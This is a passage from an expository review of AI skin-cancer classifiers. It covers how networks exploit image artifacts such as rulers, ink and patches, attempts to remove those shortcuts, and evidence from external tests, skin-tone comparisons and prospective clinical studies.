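In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues used "trap sets", in which an artifact is associated with melanoma in the training set but with benign lesions in the test set. Suppose a collection contains 100 melanomas and 100 nevi photographed with rulers. If 80 of the melanomas and 20 of the nevi go in the training set and the rest go in the test set, the lesions with rulers will be mostly melanomas in training and mostly nevi in testing. A network that relies on rulers will then do badly on the test.

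Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, split images so that artifacts correlated with melanoma in opposite directions in the training and test sets, and made theSTRENGTH of this effect adjustable. A setting between 0 and 1 gives the probability that the software assigns an image to a set by this rule instead of at random. At the maximum setting, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set. For dark corners, the correlations were 0.36 and −0.44.

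The trap did not work for every artifact. Patches remained associated with benign lesions in both sets, so the test would not expose a network that relied on them to classify lesions as benign. The correlation for gel bubbles hardly changed.

### Unlearning artifacts

Adversarial unlearning is meant to remove information about an artifact from a neural network's internal features. Shared layers extract features from the image and pass them to two branches, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts whether the artifact is present.

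Both branches learn to make better predictions. The shared layers, however, receive the artifact branch's feedback with its sign reversed, so they change in whatever way makes the artifact harder to detect. This is called gradient reversal. For a weight w in the shared layers, the update is proportional to

−(∂L_diagnosis/∂w − μ × ∂L_artifact/∂w)

L_diagnosis and L_artifact are the errors of the two branches, and μ controls the strength of the unlearning. Suppose that increasing w reduces the diagnosis error at a rate of 2 and the artifact error at a rate of 10. With μ = 0.3, the net benefit is 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so training lowers w. If the increase instead reduced the diagnosis error at a rate of 4, the net benefit would be +1 and training would raise w, even though a higher w also helps detect the artifact.

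In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues applied this method to all seven artifacts they had labelled, with a separate branch for each. They compared it with ordinary training and with training on the averaged backgrounds described earlier. The table gives the AUCs for ResNet18, the network they tested with all three approaches.

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
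|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Unlearning seven artifacts | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Unlearning improved the network's performance on the trap test from slightly worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. Bissoto and colleagues also tried more training images, more complex artifact branches and unlearning at a later layer, but none of these helped. They concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem.

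The results on the Atlas images were more encouraging, with a gain of 0.038 on the dermoscopic ones. A larger network with unlearning reached 0.701 on ordinary photographs, but the team did not train the same network without unlearning, so it is unclear whether unlearning helped.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei argued that using seven branches at once might have hidden the benefit, because some could have interfered with others. They dealt with ink and rulers separately. To create a strong shortcut, they removed benign images with the artifact from the training set and added many altered copies of the melanoma images with it. They then tested the networks on the Heidelberg lesions, with and without the artifact.

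Gradient reversal raised the AUC on inked lesions from 0.902 to 0.957. On lesions pictured with rulers, the best method raised it from 0.831 to 0.958. This method combined gradient reversal with a "confusion loss", which trains the shared layers to make the artifact branch give every answer the same probability. Without the artifacts, the networks had an AUC of at least 0.99, so both artifacts still lowered performance somewhat.

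This shows that unlearning can weaken a strong, known shortcut. It is less informative about ordinary training data, because the team created the shortcut and the test lesions were easy to classify. In the *CAMEO* experiments, using gradient reversal to discourage reliance on the brightness of the image border gave 73.4% accuracy on altered backgrounds, no better than the 74.5% average for ordinary training.

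### Training on the worst group

Bissoto and colleagues had more success in 2022 by dividing the training images into groups, each with a particular combination of artifacts and diagnosis, such as benign lesions with rulers and dark corners. Seven artifacts and two diagnoses allow 2⁷ × 2 = 256 groups, of which more than 90 contained images.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. The team used a method called GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest average error:

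Loss = the largest value, over all groups g, of the average error in g

Suppose rulers appear in the images of 990 melanomas and 10 nevi. A network that calls every lesion with a ruler a melanoma is wrong on only 1% of these images. But it is wrong on every image in the group of nevi with rulers, so GroupDRO penalises the shortcut heavily.

The team trained on 12,360 images from ISIC 2019 and tested on 6,182 others, using the strongest trap. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.58 and GroupDRO gave 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.74 when the team also edited the test images, replacing each lesion's surroundings with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame.

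Editing the test images in this way also raised the ordinary network's AUC above 0.72. That network had therefore learned useful lesion features despite the strong shortcut, but the artifacts had outweighed them in its predictions. Most of the improvement did not require retraining.

The gains did not reliably carry over to other image collections. GroupDRO helped on one dermoscopic collection whose dark corners resembled those in the training images, but not on the dermoscopic Atlas images, whose rulers looked different. Adding the noise lowered performance on three of the four outside collections. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to avoid particular artifacts without relying more on medically meaningful features.

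### Repairs for unknown artifacts

Most of these methods require someone to identify the artifact first. Painting and penalties need its location, while unlearning and GroupDRO need a label for every training image. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei labelled rulers entirely by hand. They consider this quick and doable without medical training, but people can label only the artifacts they can see.

Automatic labelling reduces the work, but researchers still have to choose which artifacts to suspect. Bissoto and colleagues labelled the ISIC 2019 images with networks trained on their earlier hand-made labels, which covered the same seven artifacts. Xiang and colleagues did not use labels to find descriptions of patches, but they used the images' known source to decide which descriptions should trigger the filter.

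Bissoto and colleagues also tested Representation Self-Challenging, a method that needs no artifact labels. During training, it repeatedly switches off the features that most affect the prediction, so the network has to learn others. On the strongest trap test, it reached an AUC of 0.59, almost the same as ordinary training. One likely difficulty is that the method cannot distinguish artifacts from real signs of disease when both strongly affect the prediction.

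Repainting the background avoids the need to list every artifact, but it assumes that the unwanted clues lie outside the lesion. Hair across the lesion and a colour tint from the camera would remain. *CAMEO* also had to exclude rulers by hand.

Information recorded with an image can sometimes serve as a proxy for an artifact that isn't visible. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained networks to unlearn image dimensions because ISIC had told them that dimensions were a good guide to the instrument used. With the confusion loss, one network's AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.908 on a set of 100 dermoscopic images and from 0.616 to 0.674 on the Atlas's ordinary photographs, but barely changed on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. Another network got worse on all three sets. They recommend recording the instrument itself, because image dimensions may not identify it in other collections.

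### Why a successful repair can lower the score

A shortcut raises the score on a benchmark that contains it, so removing the shortcut can lower that score. Suppose a network recognises 80% of cancers and 80% of benign lesions from the lesion alone, but also calls every image with a patch benign. In the Archive selection that Nauta and colleagues used, 46.5% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones had patches. If lesions with patches are no easier than the others, the network's specificity is

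0.465 + 0.535 × 0.80 = 0.893

A perfect repair would reduce this to 0.80 and leave sensitivity unchanged. The network would score worse on the benchmark but perform as well as before in a clinic without patches. In a clinic that put a patch beside every lesion, the original network would miss every cancer, while the repaired one would still catch 80%.

A network's score may fall because a repair damaged useful features, so a lower score does not prove that the repair worked. A repair can also succeed without lowering the score. Nauta's retrained network, for example, had slightly higher specificity and slightly lower sensitivity than the original. Developers need to test the repaired network on images in which the artifact is absent or equally common with every diagnosis, and on pairs of images that differ only in the artifact.

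### When an artifact carries real information

An artifact can be a useful clue in the clinic where the image was taken. A ruler, for example, may reflect a doctor's suspicion. If rulers appeared in 13% of a clinic's cancerous images and 5% of its benign ones, as in the rough count by Rieger and colleagues, and 2% of its lesions were cancers, the probability of cancer for a lesion with a ruler would be

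(0.02 × 0.13) / (0.02 × 0.13 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 5%

In a clinic where nurses photograph every lesion with a ruler, the probability would stay at 2%. A network that had learned the first clinic's pattern of ruler use would overestimate the risk for every patient in the second.

Even in the first clinic, the doctor learns little from the ruler. If the doctor included it because they were already worried, and it raises the software's score, they may mistake the result for an independent second opinion. The ruler could be more useful to someone who did not examine the patient, such as a specialist reviewing the image remotely, but a written note of the doctor's concern would be clearer.

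Rulers also show a lesion's size. Without a consistent scale, a small mole photographed close up can look as large as a melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues removed size information from their edited test images for this reason. Recording the diameter separately would preserve the medical information without requiring the network to read a ruler.

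## Tests on images from other hospitals, devices and patients

Most accuracy figures for dermoscopic AI come from internal tests, in which researchers train a network on part of an image collection and test it on the rest. The test images therefore come from the same hospitals and cameras as the training images and contain the same kinds of artifacts. An external test uses images from hospitals, devices or patients that played no part in training. It gives a better idea of how the network would perform in another clinic, where a shortcut that raised the internal score may stop working.

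### Why a random split keeps the artifacts

If a researcher randomly sets aside 20% of the Archive images that Nauta and colleagues used, the test set will contain about 3,860 benign images, roughly 1,795 of them with a coloured patch, and about 501 malignant images, none with a patch. The rule "no patch means cancer" therefore has an AUC of about 0.73 on both the training images and the test images. A larger collection would not help, and neither would cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, because every split has the same pattern.

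Researchers still describe tests on held-out images from the training dataset as independent. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* (2026) uses 80% of the ISIC 2019 images for training and validation and the other 20% for "independent testing". The test set contains 2,575 of the 12,875 nevi and 904 of the 4,522 melanomas, almost exactly 20% of each, so the mix of diagnoses matches too. Such a test can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training images, provided that no patient appears in both the training and test images, but not that it depends on a particular camera or one hospital's habits.

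### How images from elsewhere differ

Another clinic may use a different camera, lighting or gel, which changes how the same lesion looks. Its patients may have other kinds of lesion, including diseases the network was not trained to identify. They may also differ in age, sex or skin tone, which affect both the risk of cancer and the appearance of the skin.

Different hospitals usually have both different devices and different patients. If a network does badly at a new hospital, the cause may be the camera, or the hospital may treat harder cases. To find the cause, researchers have to hold some of the differences constant, for example by comparing patients with light and dark skin who had the same diagnosis at the same hospital.

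### The 2019 ISIC Grand Challenge

In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022), Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed 64 teams' predictions for 8,238 dermoscopic images. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on the images from Barcelona.

Barcelona had supplied about 12,400 of the 25,331 training images, more than HAM10000 had, so this drop does not measure a loss of accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals. The training and test images did show different lesions. The Barcelona test images were harder because many showed unusual lesions and some showed conditions absent from the training data. The median algorithm scored 68% on HAM10000, 49% on the Barcelona images with familiar diagnoses and 42% on all the Barcelona images. Most of the drop therefore occurred on diagnoses included in the training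 data.

The algorithms performed especially poorly on lesions with little pigment. On average, the 25 best recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of non-pigmented ones. For nevi, the figures were 83% and 35%.

The test set also included images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied no training images. These are probably the images labelled "external" in the results. The same 25 algorithms recognised 75% of the external melanomas and 92% of the external nevi, compared with 70% and 74% for Barcelona. Difficult lesions therefore seem to have reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar clinics did, although Tschandl's study of the 2018 challenge had suggested the opposite, and the external images may have been unusually easy.

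One result suggests that the algorithms used the camera as a shortcut. On images from MoleMax, the Vienna clinic's mole-monitoring system, they classified 99% of nevi correctly but classified every melanoma as a nevus. Very few MoleMax images in HAM10000 show melanoma, so a network could learn to recognise the system and rule out melanoma. However, melanomas found through monitoring often look like nevi. All 25 algorithms made the same error on every MoleMax melanoma, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful, too few to decide between these explanations.

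The algorithms recognised 71% of melanomas in images without pen marks and 53% in images with them. This is surprising because algorithms that had simply learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma should have recognised more of the melanomas in the marked images. The marked and unmarked images showed different lesions, though, so the ink may not have caused the difference.

### Diagnoses missing from the training data

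About a quarter of the test images showed conditions that were not in the training set, such as scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026) gives the number as 2,047. The organisers asked entrants to put these images in a ninth category.

The 25 best algorithms correctly classified 11% of the images of unfamiliar conditions, about what random guessing among nine categories would achieve. They gave 47.1% a malignant diagnosis, so doctors who followed their advice might have biopsied nearly half of these mostly benign conditions. The most common wrong answer was basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that is often pink. Combalia and colleagues note that most of the unfamiliar conditions were also pink.

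This problem arises partly because a classifier's probabilities for the known diagnoses usually have to add up to 1, so it must give a picture of psoriasis one of those diagnoses even if the picture resembles none of them. Some teams tried to detect unfamiliar images by looking for probabilities spread over many diagnoses. The winning team trained its algorithm on extra images of healthy skin, warts and cysts, but the algorithm still put only 1.6% of images of unfamiliar conditions in the right category.

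Eighteen dermatologists judged some of the same images. They put 26% of the conditions missing from the algorithms' training data in the right category, compared with an average of 6% for all the algorithms. On melanoma, the three best algorithms were correct 70% of the time and the dermatologists 62%. A program can therefore outperform doctors on the diseases it was trained on and still be unsafe to use when a patient's lesion could be something else.

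### An outside collection of dermoscopic images

*Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnostics* (2022) reproduced leading networks, trained them on the ISIC 2019 images and tested them on 26,591 dermoscopic images from a new collection. Accuracy fell significantly for nevi, melanomas and actinic keratoses. The networks misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas, and did so regardless of how deeply the tumour had grown.

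The researchers also simulated triage, in which software decides which lesions a doctor needs to see. The networks caught 99.7% of the lesions that needed attention, but they had to flag 92.7% of all lesions to do so. Their specificity was 8.2%, so doctors could have skipped only 82 of every 1,000 lesions that did not need attention.

A poor threshold could explain part of this result, as it could for some of the Heidelberg scale bars. The new clinic could correct that part by choosing its own threshold, but this would not correct poor ranking. An external test should therefore report the AUC as well as the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the developer set in advance.

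### Skin tone

The main evidence on skin tone comes from ordinary photographs, not dermoscopic images. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset of 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff usually took the photographs with a clinic smartphone from about six inches away. DDI includes 208 images of light skin (types I–II on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale) and 207 of dark skin (types V–VI).

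The team matched each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin, where possible with the same diagnosis and from a patient of the same sex and similar age. They also matched the dates of the photos to within three years, because phone cameras had improved. This matching makes it less likely that a difference between the two groups comes from the mix of diseases or the camera.

They tested ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a network trained only on HAM10000. The table gives the AUCs.

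| Images | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| All of DDI | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DDI, light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DDI, dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| DDI, common diseases only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm was no better than guessing. At its original threshold, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin (about 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (about 11 of 48).

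Performance was also poor on light skin, so most of the overall drop has causes other than skin tone. The HAM10000 network's AUC was 0.20 lower for light-skinned patients than in its original test, and another 0.15 lower for dark-skinned patients. One cause is that the network was trained only on dermoscopic images but tested here on ordinary photographs. Rare diseases also lowered the scores, and even the benign lesions had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy. An unfamiliar hospital is a less likely cause, at least for DeepDerm. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021), an earlier analysis of 440 of these images, notes that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites.

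In the 2021 analysis, the HAM10000 network had the highest AUC of the three, but at its threshold it detected only 4% of the cancers and classified most lesions as benign. This error was in the opposite direction from the one in the triage simulation.

Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin when they judged the photographs alone. The majority opinion of three dermatologists identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Each group had so few cancers that this difference could be due to chance, despite the paper's very small p-value. The gap among common diseases, 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin, is more convincing. Such gaps matter for AI because many developers use dermatologists' opinions as training labels.

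Further training on DDI images removed the gap. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Methods that changed only the training procedure did not help. One of them, GroupDRO, left DeepDerm's AUC at 0.62 and 0.50, although the team had no skin-tone labels for the training images and had to group them by source and diagnosis instead. Once a network has trained on images from DDI, the rest of DDI is no longer an external test for it, so tests at another hospital would be needed to show whether the gap has closed there too.

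### Later evidence on patient groups

A meta-analysis of 18 studies, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), found a pooled AUC of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be higher for skin types I–III than for types IV–VI, and it fell substantially in community clinics and with smartphone images.

The cause is partly a mismatch between training images and patients. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm that was trained mainly on East Asian skin and performed poorly on white Americans. A July 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, describes darker skin as significantly under-represented in two public dermoscopic collections, HAM10000 and the ISIC Archive.

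Skin tone is hard to measure. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone and that researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it.

Performance gaps between other patient groups can change from one dataset to the next. Raumanns and colleagues trained networks on ISIC images with varying proportions of men and women, then tested them unchanged on 1,011 dermoscopic images from the Interactive Atlas and 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil. The AUC fell on both outside sets, and fell further on the photographs. Networks trained mostly on images of men did better on men in the ISIC test, but the results for men and women were closer together on the outside sets. The networks did best on patients aged 50 or under in both the ISIC images and the Brazilian photographs; the Atlas does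 not record age. A developer who finds no gap between men and women in an internal test therefore cannot assume that there will be none at another hospital.

### A foundation model against 652 physicians

*Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes the largest recent comparison of AI with doctors, which Anriot and colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology*. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took tests drawn from 1,117 cases. Each case included the patient's details, the lesion's history, and at least one ordinary photograph and one dermoscopic image. The organisers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality.

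The researchers tested an older convolutional network and two versions of the foundation model PanDerm. Participants and programs chose among nine diagnostic categories.

| Physicians or program | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
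| PanDerm, with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |

PanDerm, using only dermoscopic images, outperformed physicians with less than three years' experience, matched those with three to ten years and did worse than the most experienced. Unlike the dermatologists in the first round of Haenssle's 2018 study, these physicians had the patient's history and a photograph of the surrounding skin, but they worked from stored images and could not examine the patient.

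PanDerm was less accurate when given more information. The result does not establish why, but photographs taken in varied conditions may have introduced differences that the model had not learned to handle.

When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, PanDerm had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. It also had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. With two categories, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so

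Sensitivity ≈ 2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70

At that setting, the model missed about 30% of the cancers. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. With a lower threshold, PanDerm would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, and the high AUC suggests that this could be a good trade. A clinic that wanted to use the model for screening would need results at such a threshold. The figures count as external evidence only if none of the cases were among PanDerm's training images.

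### Language models against an older network

General-purpose language models are easier to obtain than a specialised program. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable general-purpose models available in October 2026. Lynch gave each model an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 pathology-confirmed lesions from MILK10k. The models had to choose among six diagnoses or answer "unsure". Neither refused, unlike some of the models Andrei and colleagues had tested.

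For comparison, Lynch trained Inception v3, the 2015 network that Esteva's team had also used, on 68,011 images from the ISIC Archive, which took about twenty minutes. This network received the same pairs of images but gave most weight to the dermoscopic ones.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
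| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Nevus | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All correct | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The overall gap of about 40 lesions is too large to attribute to chance, but the differences on melanoma could be random. The number of correct diagnoses also doesn't measure safety, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. GPT-6 Astra classified 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which would still lead to treatment. Inception v3 classified 14 of them as a nevus or a seborrheic keratosis, which are both benign, so patients could have been sent home with an untreated melanoma if the decision had relied on the named diagnosis alone.

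The two language models had no special training for this task, whereas Inception v3 was trained on images from the same public archive that supplied the test. Lynch removed the 200 test lesions, and every other image of the same lesions or patients, from the network's training and validation data, which rules out the most obvious data leak. However, other archive images from the same hospitals and cameras could remain, so the network may have been trained on images with similar characteristics. For Inception v3, this was a careful internal test. The language models' training data may have included the public test images, but if so, this did not help the models much.

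### Consumer apps

People who use a skin cancer app at home usually have only a phone camera. Northwestern Medicine researchers tested ten such apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on December 1, 2026. None of the apps met the accuracy benchmarks for both detecting worrying lesions and recognizing harmless ones, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

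One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. Twenty cases is a small sample, but an app that detected 20% of melanomas would have only about a 1% chance of missing all 20. The results are weak evidence about dermoscopic systems in clinics, because the apps use ordinary photographs and no trained person chooses the lesion or takes the picture.

### What a good external score can hide

A network can keep a shortcut and still pass an external test if the new hospital takes pictures in the same way. In the earlier example of purple rings, a rule based on ink alone had an AUC of 0.75. Suppose a second hospital also rings lesions before surgery, and ink appears in 50% of its melanoma images and 10% of its nevus images. There the rule's AUC is

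(0.50 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70

If a model relies on artifacts that also appear in the external test images, its accuracy may drop only slightly, which would look like good generalisation. Something similar may have happened with the networks that Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC images with the lesion hidden, which scored about as well on the Atlas as on ISIC. Researchers can make an external test more revealing by choosing hospitals with different photographic routines and reporting results separately for images with and without each artifact.

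The choice of cases can also make a network look more or less accurate than it is. DDI and Lynch's test contain only biopsied lesions, so neither can show how many ordinary moles a network would flag. Prospective studies, which enrol patients as they arrive at a clinic, are better suited to measuring this.

Finally, a high overall score can conceal a group of patients for whom the network fails. If 95% of the cancers in a test are on light skin, and the network detects 90% of those but only 30% of the ones on dark skin, its overall sensitivity is

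0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87%

Pham and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the subgroups before the test and report the uncertainty for each. Choosing in advance matters because someone who checks enough subgroups afterwards will find one that did badly by chance. The uncertainty is often large. DeepDerm's 23% sensitivity on dark skin is based on 48 cancers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 37%. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, a test needs about 60 cancers in the subgroup. If that subgroup accounts for 5% of cancers, an ordinary sample would need about 1,200 cancers in total, so researchers usually have to seek out such patients.

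## Prospective studies in clinics

In a prospective diagnostic study, researchers decide in advance which patients to enrol, which program and threshold to test, and how to establish each diagnosis. They then photograph lesions as patients come in. Ideally, the program scores each lesion before anyone knows the pathology result, so nobody can use the result to drop difficult cases or adjust the threshold. The doctors in the comparison examine the patient in person. Researchers can also show them the score and ask whether it would change how they treat the lesion.

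### Which lesions enter a study

Most of these studies enrol only lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, and a doctor selects 100 for removal, including 18 of the melanomas. A program tested on those 100 lesions detects 17 of the 18, a sensitivity of 94%. The test doesn't show whether the program would have detected the two melanomas left in place, or how many of the 898 other remaining lesions it would have flagged. If it would have missed both melanomas, its sensitivity in the clinic is 17/20, or 85%.

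When a study enrolls every lesion, researchers have to rely on follow-up visits or expert opinion to diagnose the ones that nobody removes, and either can miss a slow-growing melanoma.

Many studies also test only whether a program can identify melanoma. They count "not melanoma" as a correct answer for a basal cell carcinoma, even though the patient needs treatment. Whether the program or the doctors do better can also depend on the diagnostic task. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that in the comparison of PanDerm with 652 physicians, the program was better at separating benign from malignant lesions, while the most experienced doctors were better at choosing among nine diagnoses.

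### Eleven studies and their average

Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found and pooled 11 prospective studies of dermoscopy that were published between 2000 and July 2025 and each included at least 20 confirmed melanomas. Nine measured dermatologists' performance, five tested AI alone, and only one tested dermatologists working with AI. Nine of the 11 enrolled only preselected lesions, and nine classified lesions only as melanoma or not melanoma.

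| Measure | AI alone | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.9% (63.6–94.5%) | 78.6% (67.5–88.1%) |
| Lowest and highest sensitivity | 16.4%, 100% | 41.8%, 96.6% |
| Pooled specificity (95% confidence interval) | 75.6% (64.5–85.6%) | 75.3% (63.3–84.3%) |
| Lowest and highest specificity | 37.4%, 98.3% | 29.3%, 97.0% |

The pooled figures for AI and dermatologists are nearly identical, and Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues conclude that AI performs at dermatologist level. But the individual programs ranged from one that missed five in six melanomas to one that missed none, so the pooled figures may not reflect the performance of the one program a hospital buys.

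The pooled figures are also unweighted averages, so a result from 18 melanomas counts as much as one from 140. The five AI studies produced ten results, because some tested several programs or versions. The sensitivities were 16.4%, 50.9%, 81.6%, 83.1%, 88.1%, 95.0%, 96.8%, 97.0%, 100% and 100%, with an average of 80.9%. Four of the ten results are for a single product, DERM. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports its performance at two British hospitals. The two lowest sensitivities come from one study, and the other eight results average 92.7% sensitivity and 70.5% specificity.

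*Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, which covers studies up to January 2026, used a statistical model that allows for differences between studies. Excluding DERM, it estimated AI's sensitivity at 75.7%, with a confidence interval from 42.8% to 92.8%. The interval is so wide that AI could be much better or much worse than dermatologists.

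The same meta-analysis attributes almost all the variation between AI results to the choice of threshold, because sensitivity and the false alarm rate had a perfect positive correlation. Six results are too few to support this conclusion firmly. Two of them had nearly the same sensitivity, 83.1% and 81.6%, but false alarm rates of about 25% and 11%. Thresholds alone do not readily explain that gap, so the programs or the lesions probably differed too.

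### Three direct comparisons

Three of the studies tested dermatologists and AI on the same lesions. MacLellan and colleagues (2021) tested two FotoFinder programs in Canada, including Moleanalyzer-Pro, which the Heidelberg group had tested with ink and scale bars. Menzies and colleagues (2023) tested two phone-based programs in Australia and Austria. Winkler, Blum and colleagues (2023) conducted the German study, *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*. The table converts the published percentages into lesion counts, and *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* gives the same counts for the two FotoFinder programs in Canada.

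| Study | Doctor or program | Melanomas caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan | Dermatologists | 57 of 59 | 106 of 150 |
| MacLellan | Moleanalyzer-Pro | 52 of 59 | 32 of 150 |
| MacLellan | FotoFinder Tuebinger | 49 of 59 | 37 of 150 |
| Menzies | Specialists | 34 of 55 | 17 of 117 |
| Menzies | Seven-diagnosis program | 28 of 55 | 7 of 117 |
| Menzies | ISIC program | 9 of 55 | 2 of 117 |
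| Winkler | Dermatologists | 32 of 38 | 53 of 190 |
| Winkler | Moleanalyzer-Pro | 31 of 38 | 21 of 190 |

In every comparison, the programs raised fewer false alarms than the dermatologists but also caught fewer melanomas, though only one fewer in Winkler's study. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that dermatologists are cautious and recommend a biopsy when they are unsure.

The Canadian study's scoring exaggerated that caution by counting a dermatologist's recommendation to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma. It is sensible for a doctor to remove lesions with a 10% chance of melanoma, but this method counts nine out of ten of those decisions as errors. The programs flagged a lesion only if it scored at least 0.5, so part of the gap may come from the choice of threshold.

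Menzies and colleagues counted only the program's top diagnosis out of seven. If a program gives a lesion a 40% chance of being a nevus and a 35% chance of being a melanoma, its answer is "nevus", although a doctor would not ignore a 35% risk of melanoma. This rule may partly explain the very low sensitivity. Melanomas labelled as basal cell carcinoma also counted as missed, even though that diagnosis would have led to treatment.

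### PROVE-AI in numbers of patients' lesions

*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) reports PROVE-AI, a test of All Data Are Ext (ADAE), the open-source program that won ISIC's 2020 challenge. The study enrolled 435 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering's clinics in New York and New Jersey, with 603 lesions that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy. ADAE's threshold was the score that had caught 95% of melanomas in the 2020 challenge's test images.

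| Pathology result | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Not melanoma | 318 | 190 | 508 |
| Total | 410 | 193 | 603 |

The sensitivity of 96.8% and specificity of 37.4% given earlier were calculated from these counts. Every patient was already going to have a biopsy, so the program could only reduce the number of biopsies. Following its advice would have avoided 190 needless biopsies and missed three melanomas, or about 63 biopsies avoided for each melanoma missed.

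ADAE's specificity depended heavily on who chose the lesions. One dermatologist contributed 366 of the 508 non-melanomas and biopsied about 17 lesions for every melanoma found. ADAE cleared 45% of this doctor's non-melanomas. Another biopsied fewer than two lesions per melanoma, and ADAE flagged all 27 of that doctor's non-melanomas. Excluding the first dermatologist's lesions, ADAE cleared only 25 of 142 non-melanomas (18%). It is most useful to doctors who remove many ordinary-looking moles and adds little for those who already remove few.

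ADAE also ruled out melanoma in 60% of the non-melanomas on skin without visible sun damage but in only 33% of those on visibly sun-damaged skin. The program may have been responding to the surrounding skin, or the lesions on sun-damaged skin may have been harder to tell from melanoma.

Marchetti and colleagues checked whether dermatologists had enrolled an unusual selection of their biopsies. On 408 similar lesions that the dermatologists had not enrolled, ADAE detected all 25 melanomas and had a specificity of 34.7%, close to the main result. ADAE may not perform as well at other hospitals, because it had already been trained on images from Memorial Sloan Kettering, which supplied about a third of the 2020 training set. No patient with Fitzpatrick skin type V or VI had a biopsy during the study.

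### The same program in eight German hospitals

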